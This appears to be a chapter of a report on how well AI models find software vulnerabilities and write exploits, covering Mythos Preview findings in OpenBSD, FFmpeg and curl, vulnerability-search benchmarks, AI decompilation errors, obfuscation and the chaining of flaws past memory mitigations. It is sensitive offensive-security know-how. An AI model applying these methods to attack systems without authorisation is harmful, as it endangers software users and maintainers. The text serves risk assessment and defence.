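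Mythos Preview also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that most major video services use. FFmpeg's decoder for H.264 video divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mark blocks that belong to no slice. But the decoder doesn't limit the number of slices, and in a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats the unassigned blocks as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

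The ambiguous number dates from 2003, and a revision of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers missed it for the next 16 years, although researchers had tested FFmpeg so heavily that they wrote papers on how to fuzz such libraries. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so small random changes are unlikely to produce 65,536. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical because they think it would be hard to exploit.

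### What a search costs

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so the researchers had to pay for all of them. If each run costs $20 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, the expected cost of finding it is $20,000.

This flaw was the most serious, but the thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding. The total cost excludes the time people needed to check, report and repair the flaws. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

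Searches can be much cheaper. Hou and colleagues' system, Revelio, first has an inexpensive model read every file and suggest possible memory-safety flaws. Many wrong guesses are acceptable at this stage. A stronger model then takes the most promising ones and tries to construct an input that makes a checking tool report an error.

Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven open-source projects that had each undergone five to eight years of continuous fuzzing. It found 19 previously unknown flaws for about $300, or $16 per flaw. On a standard severity scale, the researchers rated two critical, five high and twelve moderate, but they estimated that about half of the 19 would do little harm in practice. Maintainers fixed ten within about two weeks.

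One of the flaws had been in the image-file library OpenEXR for ten years. It had an effect only if one entry in a table was longer than 255 bytes and the next was shorter than two bytes. A fuzzer would have had to produce both entries by chance, in a file that also passed all the earlier checks. A static analyser could have flagged the missing length check, but only among many similar warnings about harmless code. The model read the code, identified the conditions that mattered and built a file that met them.

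Aisle had used cheap public models only to reproduce flaws that Anthropic had already announced. Revelio also used public models, but it found 19 flaws that nobody had reported before.

### How many of the reports are right

In 2025 AI was better known among maintainers for false reports. About 5% of that year's reports to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, proved valid, according to a figure cited by Lbath and colleagues. The best systems now do far better. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, covers 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined them and judged 90.6% to be real. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities from Anthropic's models and judged 94.2% to be real.

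These figures partly address Schneier and Lie's complaint that Anthropic had not said how often its model was wrong. But they do not measure the model's raw output if another agent had already discarded some of the reports, as in the original method. They also cover only some of the 37,966 candidates on the dashboard, and the firms prioritize those that look most serious. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without outside review.

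The firms also define a real flaw broadly. They count flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, perhaps because outsiders can rarely reach the faulty code. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

The models are much less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. But in the larger May sample, reviewers confirmed the rating for only 62.4% of the 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Even among the flaws that were real, about three in ten were less serious than the model had said.

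Maintainers disagreed with the model even more often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers' lower ratings are probably closer to the truth in most cases, because maintainers know which parts of their program an outsider can reach and which dangers it is supposed to withstand. Garrity suspects that Claude's ratings were generic because nobody with expertise in rating severity had written its instructions.

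Garrity also doubts the reported share of findings that are real flaws, because Anthropic's public ledger then listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence because a duplicate is a real flaw, Anthropic may withdraw a finding for reasons other than error, and maintainers had received about 2,100 findings that did not yet have a confirmed fix.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, Stenberg, describes a small test in which Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team checked all five over several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already describes. No checking tool could have caught these false alarms, because they concerned what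 curl's developers promise users.

The scan also reported about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but he considers all modern AI models good at finding flaws and much better than traditional analysers. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, so those tools had already removed the easier flaws before Mythos searched the code.

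Mythos did not find every flaw in curl, either. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort after the scan led to a release that fixed 18 flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low. One had been in the program for 25 years, so it was there during the scan. A short list of findings from one AI scan is therefore not good evidence that a program is nearly free of flaws.

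Even when most of an AI's reports are correct, they can leave maintainers with a lot of unimportant work. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a separate AI scan in which 41 of 45 findings were genuine problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and wondered whether to keep taking part. AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into.

### Tests by outside researchers

Anthropic chose which of its discoveries to publish, so tests with a fixed set of tasks are a useful check. An early one was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which held the final in August 2025. Lbath and colleagues list the entrants among the systems that were already finding and patching flaws in open-source projects at that time. But the organisers had planted some of the flaws, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than programmers' accidental mistakes.

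Later tests use real flaws. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents received a description of a known flaw and had to trigger it, which tests only part of the work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the description. Agents got the source code of an old version of a program, typically about 600,000 lines, and had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The test has 920 tasks from 139 projects. With a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task, GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 in 39.7%. Without the spending limit, Opus 4.6 reached 66.3%, so much of the difference came from its higher price.

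The agents often found a different flaw from the one the researchers intended them to find. GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of the tasks, but its repair removed the intended flaw in only 22.2%. The 65.9% figure matters more to an attacker who would accept any flaw, while the 22.2% figure matters more to a defender who has to find them all.

Repeating the search has limited benefit. Shi and colleagues report that agents which failed once usually failed again in the same way unless someone told them what had gone wrong, an example of the blind spots that identical copies share. With such feedback, two older Claude models improved by five to seven percentage points.

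All 920 flaws were public, so a model could have remembered them from its training data instead of finding them. For two older models, the researchers compared success rates on flaws published before and after each model's training data ended. Without a spending limit, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.2% of the older flaws and 34.8% of the newer ones, which suggests that memory did not help it. GPT-5.2's success rate was 21.7% on the older flaws and 13.0% on the newer ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the test does not rule out some help from memory.

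Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose harder targets for *SEC-bench Pro*: the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, which run the code in web pages. They told each agent which part of the source code to examine and what type of flaw to look for, and they forbade fuzzing so that agents had to reason about the code. GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 tasks, or 58%. It solved 77% of the Linux tasks but fewer than half of the browser tasks. Linux flaws are easier to reach because a program can call the kernel directly, whereas the browser flaws appear only after JavaScript code has put the engine into an unusual internal state.

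Different models also found different flaws. GPT-5.5 solved 46 of the Firefox tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 29, but both solved only 20 of the same tasks. This supports Guo and colleagues' suggestion that defenders could repair every flaw their AI finds and still miss flaws that an attacker's AI finds. It also suggests that defenders should search with more than one model.

These scores understate what AI could do by December 2026. Both tests used models from the first half of the year or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them. Lee and colleagues could not include newer Claude models because built-in safeguards blocked such work. Of the open-weight models in their test, which anyone can download, the best solved only 13 of the 344 tasks. Yet Lbath and colleagues report that by October a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was right in 94.5% of its findings in one large codebase.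 That figure can't be compared with the test scores, because a model can be right about nearly everything it reports and still miss most of the flaws.

How a system searches can matter as much as which model it uses. Hou and colleagues gave several systems 100 files, each with a known flaw. One system, Revelio, found 175 flaws in total with its two cheaper models, while the coding agent Claude Code found 55 with the stronger Opus 4.7 at a similar cost. Someone who tries a new model with a simple instruction may therefore greatly underestimate what it can find.

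The tests provide little evidence about how well AI finds logic flaws. Shi and colleagues left these flaws out because they cause no crash that a machine could score, and most large tests have the same difficulty. The evidence that AI finds logic flaws comes mainly from individual discoveries, such as the one in Rocket.Chat, so nobody has a good estimate of how many it misses.

### Whether human-level skill is enough

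A good network programmer can follow the OpenBSD flaw once someone has explained it. Another flaw that Mythos Preview discovered is even easier to understand. FreeBSD, a related operating system, copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96, which is essentially the same mistake as in the greeting function. The flaw stayed there for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues conclude that people skip such code because they assume somebody must already have checked it. An AI that can examine every important file does not need to make that assumption.

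Similarly, in his work on curl, Stenberg has seen AI find only new instances of known kinds of vulnerability, though more of them than earlier tools found. Carlini and colleagues say the same of their model and point out that most human researchers do not discover new kinds either.

The models know more than any one reviewer would. Stenberg notes that they can compare code with its comments, with the rules of the protocols it implements and with the behaviour of other people's libraries. They can also examine code for computers on which curl's developers cannot run their other analysers. A specialist could do any one of these things, but few could do them all.

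Anthropic says Mythos Preview's security skills came from general progress and not from special training. Outsiders cannot check this, and any large collection of code and text contains a good deal about vulnerabilities. But results from other general-purpose models support the claim. GPT-5.4 solved 134 of Lee and colleagues' tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 201. An AI with expert general programming ability would probably be able to find vulnerabilities whether or not its developer wanted it to.

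Human-level AI might even be better than current AI in some areas. In the runs that Shi and colleagues examined, the agent sometimes lost track of how data moved through a program, gave up after a few wrong guesses or lacked knowledge of subjects such as cryptography. A skilled specialist in the relevant subject would make some of these mistakes less often. Elsewhere, the best models may already match people. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview and, according to Anthropic, considers the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

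Mythos Preview found an overlooked coding mistake in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use for encrypted connections. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and so impersonate a bank, for example. The programmers had implemented the certificate check incorrectly, and they could fix it with a patch.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

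A program can follow such an algorithm perfectly and still have the weakness. A reviewer would not find it by comparing the code with its specification, because the flaw is in the specification. Patching a few lines would not remove it, so the owners of every affected system would have to switch to another algorithm. Cryptographers examine widely used algorithms closely, so finding these weaknesses probably took more than ordinary specialist skill.

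Finding a missing length check does not take that kind of insight, so the evidence from OpenBSD, curl and the other projects still supports the claim that human-level AI is enough to find unknown flaws in source code. But Mozilla hopes to remove every flaw that an attacker could find partly because, in its experience, AI finds only what an elite researcher could have found, and that no longer seems to be true, at least in cryptography.

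## Whether AI can work in any programming language and on compiled programs

The agents in these searches could read the source code. Most of it was in C or C++, and models have an enormous amount of public code in those languages to learn from. Much important software has neither advantage. Banks still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. Some manufacturers program their machines in languages nobody else uses, and most commercial products reach customers only as binaries.

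### Skill in one language helps with another

Nearly all programming languages have variables, conditions, loops and functions, and a forgotten length check is much the same mistake in Fortran as in C. A good programmer with a manual can usually learn to read a new language within days. A model that has learned the ideas these languages share can do something similar, and an agent can also run the compiler, which rejects malformed code and reports which line caused the error.

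Some knowledge applies to only one language, though. In PHP, which runs many websites, the ordinary comparison `==` treats the texts "0e12" and "0e99" as equal because it reads both as the number zero. A login check that compares scrambled passwords this way can accept a wrong password, and a reviewer who knew only C would not notice the problem.

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, measured how much models depend on having seen a language. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o, the same 227 hard tasks in nine languages. The models had one attempt at each task and could not run their code. They solved 59% to 89% of the tasks in Python and Java, and 27% to 84% in five rarer languages such as Lua, R and Racket. In Gleam and MoonBit, which were so new that the models had barely seen them, they solved 0% to 1%.

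GitHub, the largest public code site, held about 21.5 million Python projects at the time, 22,200 in Racket and 400 in MoonBit. The models therefore kept much of their skill when training text was a thousand times scarcer, but lost nearly all of it when there was almost none. Extra training on the little available code raised the score on the new languages to more than 25%. A company with a private language could do the same with its own code, which outsiders would not have.

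Few programmers would do well either if they had to write in an unfamiliar language from memory. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let six newer agents run their code and learn from the errors. The agents had to solve 80 short problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, in each of four languages invented as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a punctuation mark. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11%, Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting averaged 99.7%. The same six agents had scored within seven percentage points of each other on a standard test of repairs to Python projects.

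The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Describing the method to weaker agents hardly helped them, but giving Sonnet 4.6 a small library of helper code raised its score from 12 problems to 64. The weaker agents apparently lacked the skill to build the tool, not just the idea for it.

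This is good evidence that a strong agent can learn to write an unfamiliar language while it works, but weaker evidence that it can find flaws in code written in one. The problems were short, and the internet has many explanations of Brainfuck, while a manufacturer's private language may have no public manual. Writing a Python program that produces Brainfuck also does little to help an agent read Brainfuck that someone else wrote.

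AI agents can also cost more to use in rarer languages, because users pay by the token (a unit of text). *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that agents can use far more tokens in these languages, partly because they struggle with the syntax and sometimes write a draft in Python before translating it.

*LoLBench* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in large systems and found that they did better in Python, C, C++ and Rust than in other languages, though the tasks were hard in every language. The results also depended on the software that ran the model. With Opus 5, the coding tool Claude Code completed 32% of the Python tasks and none of the C or C++ tasks, while another tool, OpenCode, completed 8% of the Python tasks and 14.3% of the C and C++ tasks. A poor score in a language may therefore partly reflect the tool rather than the model's knowledge of the language.

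### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

MirrorCode is a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent has to rewrite an entire program without its source code or internet access. It can run the original with any input but can't read it, and it gets the documentation and some sample tests. The copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one third that the agent can't see, so a program that only stored the answers to the sample tests would fail.

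In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Strictly speaking, the rebuild failed, because even the best versions passed only 2,000 of the 2,001 tests.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400, according to a paper that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 466*. Seventeen of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored above 99%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at the launch with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs.

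All the programs that Epoch AI has named are open source, so the models had probably seen the originals during training. Memorisation does not seem to explain most of the successes, because the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently memorised in part. But Epoch AI does not rule out that memorisation helped.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task with 200 programs, some as large as FFmpeg and the database SQLite. None of the nine models tested rebuilt any program completely. MirrorCode gave its agents sample tests and enough money for days or weeks of work, which may explain some of the difference.

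These tests show that AI can learn a great deal about a program from its behaviour alone, but not that it can find the program's flaws that way. An agent that saw only how the greeting function handles ordinary names would probably write a version with a correct length check, and would never learn that the original lacked one. Finding the flaw requires examining the binary.

### What a compiler destroys

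Consider another invented function, which decides whether a customer may withdraw money.

```c
int can_withdraw(struct account *a, int amount) {
    /* staff may overdraw by 500 */
    int limit = a->is_staff ? 500 : 0;
    return amount <= a->balance + limit;
}
```

A compiler might turn it into something like the following simplified code. The names `r0` to `r3` stand for registers, which are small storage slots in the processor. At the start, `r0` holds the address of the account and `r1` holds the amount.

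```
1   load     r2, [r0+4]
2   set      r3, 500
3   compare  r2, 0
4   jump-if-not-equal  6
5   set      r3, 0
6   load     r2, [r0]
7   add      r3, r2
8   compare  r1, r3
9   set-if-signed-less-or-equal  r0
10  return
```

Compiling removed the comment and the words "account", "staff" and "balance". The binary refers only to a number at the start of some block of memory and another number four bytes further on. Other source code could have produced the same ten instructions, so nobody can recover the original with certainty. But the instructions preserve the behaviour completely, because they are all that the processor executes.

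A disassembler turns the bytes of a binary into a readable list of instructions like this one. A decompiler also groups the instructions into expressions, conditions and loops, usually in a rough form of C. Traditional decompilers, such as Ghidra from the US National Security Agency, follow fixed rules and leave visible gaps where the rules can't determine something. For example, they would call the amount `param_2` and the account `param_1`. Their output is tedious to read but usually close to what the machine does.

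A language model can turn that output into code that looks as if a person had written it.

```c
int fits_quota(struct user *u, unsigned size) {
    int bonus = u->premium ? 500 : 0;
    return size <= u->quota + bonus;
}
```

The word `unsigned` changes what the function does, unlike the mistaken story about storage quotas. It means that the number cannot be negative, which seems sensible for a size. But the original accepts negative amounts, so a customer could ask to withdraw −100. That request passes the check, and if the program then subtracts −100 from the balance, the customer gains 100. In the reconstruction, −100 becomes 4,294,967,196, which the check rejects. This plausible guess removed the flaw from the reconstruction, although instruction 9 shows that the comparison allowed for negative numbers.

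The binary has one advantage over the source code, because it is what runs. Compilers sometimes delete a check that the programmer wrote when the rules of the language allow them to assume it can never fail. A reviewer who reads only the source would believe the check was still there.

### Reconstructions that read well and are wrong

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, found such errors in real reconstructions. Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether the rebuilt code compiled and passed a few fixed tests. Liu and colleagues used a fuzzer to generate many more inputs from the original function, then compared the results of the original and rebuilt code. One function converts an index into a position on a grid whose last band of columns is narrower than the others. Two AI decompilers produced versions that passed all ten of the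 usual tests, none of which reached the last band. On 100 new inputs, these versions matched the original 70 and 66 times, while Ghidra's clumsier output matched it every time.

Across the three standard collections that come with fixed tests, 4.9% of the reconstructions that passed every test behaved differently from the original code on some new input. The results were worse on 291 functions from real projects. Ghidra's output compiled for 75% of these functions and behaved identically to the original for 74%. After an AI system called LLM4Decompile rewrote that output, 90% compiled but only 62% behaved identically. Traditional tools leave a visible gap where they lack information, whereas the AI systems tended to invent a type, field or function call, and code with such inventions went wrong far more often.

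The study's most important test for security work used 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of them, but in 25 cases the input that crashed the original did not crash the decompiled version. Anyone who searched only the AI's version would have judged those 25 functions safe. Ghidra's own output lost none of the crashes.

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?*, tested such methods on different kinds of binary. Stripping the names made little difference to the best methods. Reconstruction got steadily harder as the compiler optimised the code more heavily, rearranging it to run faster. The methods also did worse on code for the small processors in many connected devices, where even the best one recovered working behaviour for only 41% of the functions. That fits Schneier and Lie's warning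 that models may do poorly on unusual software, such as that in medical devices.

Kohli and colleagues then gave a medium-sized open model small samples of functions in six languages. Its reconstructions of C functions worked 47% of the time, or 59% after it could respond to the compiler's error messages. For functions originally in C++, Rust, Go, Fortran or Ada, the success rate was between 1% and 13% when the model had to write in the same language. Many of the failures in C++ and Rust came from wrong declarations, which prevented the test from calling the function. When the model could write everything in C, its success rate after compiler feedback rose from 12% to 27% for C++ functions and from 1% to 10% for Rust functions.

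Someone looking for flaws needs an accurate description of what the program does, but not its original language. Compilation therefore removes part of the language problem, because programs in every language become the same kinds of instructions. Some of the problem remains because Go and Rust binaries contain a lot of extra code for tasks such as managing memory and checking array limits, and the model often failed to express that code in C.

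Neither study included the strongest closed models. In the study by Kohli and colleagues, a larger model did considerably better than a smaller one, and compiler feedback also helped, so these percentages are probably well below what the best agents of late 2026 could achieve. The risk of a convincing but incorrect reconstruction will probably remain after these scores are out of date. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found that textual similarity between two pieces of code is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) points out that an analyst who starts from an incorrect reconstruction may draw false conclusions about the program.

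### Searching binaries for flaws

Automated systems were finding flaws in binaries years before language models could. In August 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. They received programs only as binaries, and had to find flaws, prove them with working inputs and repair the binaries without breaking them. They relied mainly on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would make the program reach a chosen point. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last.

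The organisers had made the problem much simpler than it is with ordinary software. They wrote the contest programs, planted the flaws, and ran everything on a special operating system that offered programs only seven basic services, while Linux offers hundreds. The challenge showed that a machine could do the whole job on a binary, but only on a small scale.

In April 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF, a difficult hacking competition that includes reverse engineering, and Claude solved none of the challenges. A year later, Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview as extremely capable at reverse engineering.

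Carlini and colleagues add one step to the search they used on open-source programs. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from a stripped binary. Agents then search the reconstruction and the binary for vulnerabilities, checking their conclusions against the binary where appropriate. The researchers say they used this method to find flaws and develop exploits in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some flaws would let an attacker shut down servers remotely. Others, in the built-in software of smartphones, let the researchers take full control of the phone. A combination of several flaws gave an ordinary user of a desktop computer powers that the system should have refused.

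Checking a reconstruction against the binary catches many of the errors that Liu and colleagues found. If the model invents a flaw, the input that should trigger it will do nothing to the real program. It is harder to catch a reconstruction that accidentally repairs a flaw, as in the withdrawal example, because nobody has a reason to check that line against the binary. Running several independent reconstructions, or reading Ghidra's literal output alongside the polished version, should reduce this risk. Searching a binary will probably still miss more flaws than searching the source code.

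Outsiders have had little chance to check these findings. In April none of the flaws had been fixed, so Carlini and colleagues named no products. They published cryptographic fingerprints of two of the reports, so that readers could later confirm that the text existed in April and had not changed, and promised to release the reports once the vendors had dealt with the flaws. Their general deadline is 135 days after a report, so any flaw they reported by mid-April should have become public by the end of August. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show whether that happened, because even in November it covered only open-source projects. Readers therefore have to rely mainly on Anthropic's word for the claim about closed software, whereas anyone can inspect the OpenBSD flaw and its fix.

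The claim is still believable. Outside experts have confirmed flaws that the same model found in open-source systems, and human specialists have found flaws in closed-source browsers and phones for decades. Much weaker models can already do part of the added step of reconstruction.

### Whether AI needed a special sense for code

People once thought that an AI might understand programs in a way no human can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested something similar in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), comparing human programmers to people who lack a sense. Humans evolved a visual system for scenes and objects but nothing similar for machine instructions, so they rely on abstract reasoning and compilers. An AI with a sense for code might surpass human programmers even if its general intelligence were fairly modest.

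AI has not needed a purpose-built sense for code. Language models process code as a sequence of tokens, as they do English, and they rely on compilers, debuggers and decompilers much as people do. Kohli and colleagues found that methods based on general-purpose models clearly outperformed models trained specially to read machine instructions. The general-purpose models did best when they started from a traditional decompiler's output. Training on billions of lines of code arguably gives a model something like a sense for it, but that sense comes from general training, and nobody had to design it. Yudkowsky may still be right that a purpose-built sense would help.

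### Obfuscated programs

Some vendors deliberately make their binaries hard to read. Such obfuscation is common in games, copy protection and malicious software. A program can keep most of its code encrypted until it runs, or translate it into instructions for an invented processor and include a simulator to run them. It can also contain conditions whose outcome never varies. For example, *x*(*x* + 1) is even for any whole number *x*, because either *x* or *x* + 1 is even. A program can put pages of meaningless code in a branch that runs only if the product is odd. A decompiler that does not recognise that the branch never runs will include that code in its output.

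Kohli and colleagues list obfuscated binaries among the cases where traditional decompilers fail. But obfuscation has limits, because the processor must eventually execute the real instructions, and someone who controls the machine can observe them. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program so that it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Their proof concerns specially built programs, so it does not establish how long any particular obfuscation product will resist analysis.

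In practice, obfuscation works mostly by making analysis slow and boring. Many people give up, or their employer won't pay for another month of work. An AI agent doesn't get bored, and a thousand copies can work on different parts of the program. Strong obfuscation may still make the search too expensive, but it also slows the program down and makes it harder for the vendor's own engineers to debug.

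### Programs that nobody outside can obtain

A sceptic might object that Anthropic gave its model ideal conditions. Carlini and colleagues worked entirely offline. The model had a copy of the program and could run it any number of times, with no defender who might notice. Breaking into a live system is a different task because the attacker knows the system only by its responses.

This objection is weak for products that customers install. An attacker can buy the same phone or download the same browser, then study it at home for months and develop a working attack before approaching a victim. Human attackers have long worked this way, so offline analysis is a realistic test of the hardest part of an attack.

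The objection is much stronger for programs that run only on a company's own servers, such as the systems behind a bank's website or a search engine. An outsider has no binary to decompile and cannot attach a debugger. If a flaw appears only for one input in a million, an agent with its own copy of the program might try them all within minutes, while an attacker who sends one request a second needs more than eleven days. The company can also notice unusual requests and block them. Running ten thousand copies of the AI makes this worse for the attacker, because they all have to send their requests to the same company's servers.

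Even so, an attacker can usually learn some of what a server runs. It usually includes open-source components, which the attacker can study elsewhere, and every visitor's browser downloads some of the company's code with its web pages. An attacker can also find some logic flaws without seeing the program. Someone with two accounts could discover the password-reset flaw by requesting a reset code for one and trying it on the other.

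MirrorCode suggests that AI is good at working out a program's rules from its responses, but its agents had documentation, a private copy of the program to run and no one trying to stop them. *SWE-Recreation* (2026) introduces a closer test, in which an agent must rebuild a website or mobile app after using it only as a customer would, through the screen, pointer and keyboard. According to *SWE-Recreation*, whether agents can do this remains largely untested. Even if they can, rebuilding an app is a different task from breaking into it.

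### What secrecy still protects

Security specialists have long warned against relying on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Many software companies have nevertheless treated hidden source code as at least some protection, and they were partly right, because it slowed attackers down. Skilled attackers still found flaws in Windows and the iPhone, but they had to spend weeks on reverse engineering before they could start looking. Most products were not worth that effort to the few people who had the skill.

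Human-level AI removes most of that protection, because it makes the scarce labour cheap. The effect should be largest for products that specialists used to ignore, such as office equipment or accounting software for a single country. These may contain flaws that are easy to find, since few people have looked for them. Products with unusual processors, private languages or strong obfuscation will probably keep more of their protection, at least for a while.

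Owners of source code still have an advantage over attackers who have only the binary. They can read names and comments that explain what the code should do, which helps most with finding logic flaws. They can also compile the program with AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors, while outsiders have to use slower tools or hope for a visible crash. In the earlier debate, Schneier expected AI to find flaws in commercial products from the binary alone. If he is right, having the source will save defenders time and make their searches more complete, but it won't prevent attackers from finding flaws.

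Secrecy also keeps out people who would help. Anyone may search open-source code and report what they find. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed software only where Anthropic has permission to test it. Criminals search without permission, so if a vendor neither invites outsiders nor searches its own code, criminals may be the only people looking for its vulnerabilities.

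Source code can also leak by accident. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code by mistakenly including a debugging file in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) notes that it was the second such leak in just over a year. Within days, the security company Adversa AI had found a critical vulnerability in the tool, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*. The timing suggests that the leak helped but does not prove it, because every customer already had a harder-to-read copy of the program.

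Keeping the whole program on a server protects it much more than keeping only its source code secret. A company can search its own code with AI as thoroughly as it likes, as Cloudflare did, while outsiders have to test their guesses on a machine the company controls. Customers also don't have to install an update when the company fixes a flaw.

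## Whether AI can turn a flaw into a working attack

An overlong name crashes the greeting function, but an attacker who wants to read a stranger's files must write an exploit that turns the crash into control of the program, usually on a system with several protections against this. For a time, AI was much worse at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, but its success rate was near zero when it tried to write exploits on its own. In April, Schneier thought this gap gave defenders a temporary advantage.

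### Why one flaw is seldom enough

The canary that guards a return address is one of several common mitigations. Address randomisation puts code and data in different places in memory each time a program or system starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where they are. Another mitigation makes each area of memory either writable or executable but never both, which stops an attacker from sending in new instructions and running them. If these fail, a sandbox such as Firefox's can still limit the damage.

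A single flaw often allows just one forbidden action, such as reading some memory or writing to it. Carlini and colleagues use the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to explain why attackers combine flaws. An attacker who can only write to memory doesn't know where to write, because the kernel randomises memory locations. A second flaw that lets them read memory can reveal the right location, and they can then use the first flaw to change the record of their permissions. An attack through a web page may need more flaws, to escape the browser's sandbox and take over the operating system.

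An attack works only if every step succeeds, so a model's ability to write complete exploits can rise suddenly. If an attack has three steps and a model succeeds at each one 30% of the time, it completes about 3% of its attacks. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it completes about 73%.

Most of these mitigations guard only against memory errors. The password-reset flaw needs no exploit in the usual sense, since anyone who can request a code can take over an account. Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money, also lack most of these protections. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on simulated copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited since the start of 2026. Mythos Preview, with eight attempts at each, was the only model to exploit all of them, and it took the equivalent of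 $35 million.

### From a crash to control

Anthropic first compared two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and Mozilla had already fixed. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice. Mythos Preview produced one 181 times and got partway to controlling the target another 29 times. The target was a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that runs web pages, without the sandbox or the browser's other outer protections. The 181 successes therefore cover only the first part of an attack on a Firefox user, and several may exploit the same flaw.

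In another test, the models had to find the flaws as well. The researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a simple crash, to 5, full control of what the program does. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten fully updated programs. That is about one entry point in 700, but the model had only one try at each and wasn't told whether there was a flaw to find.

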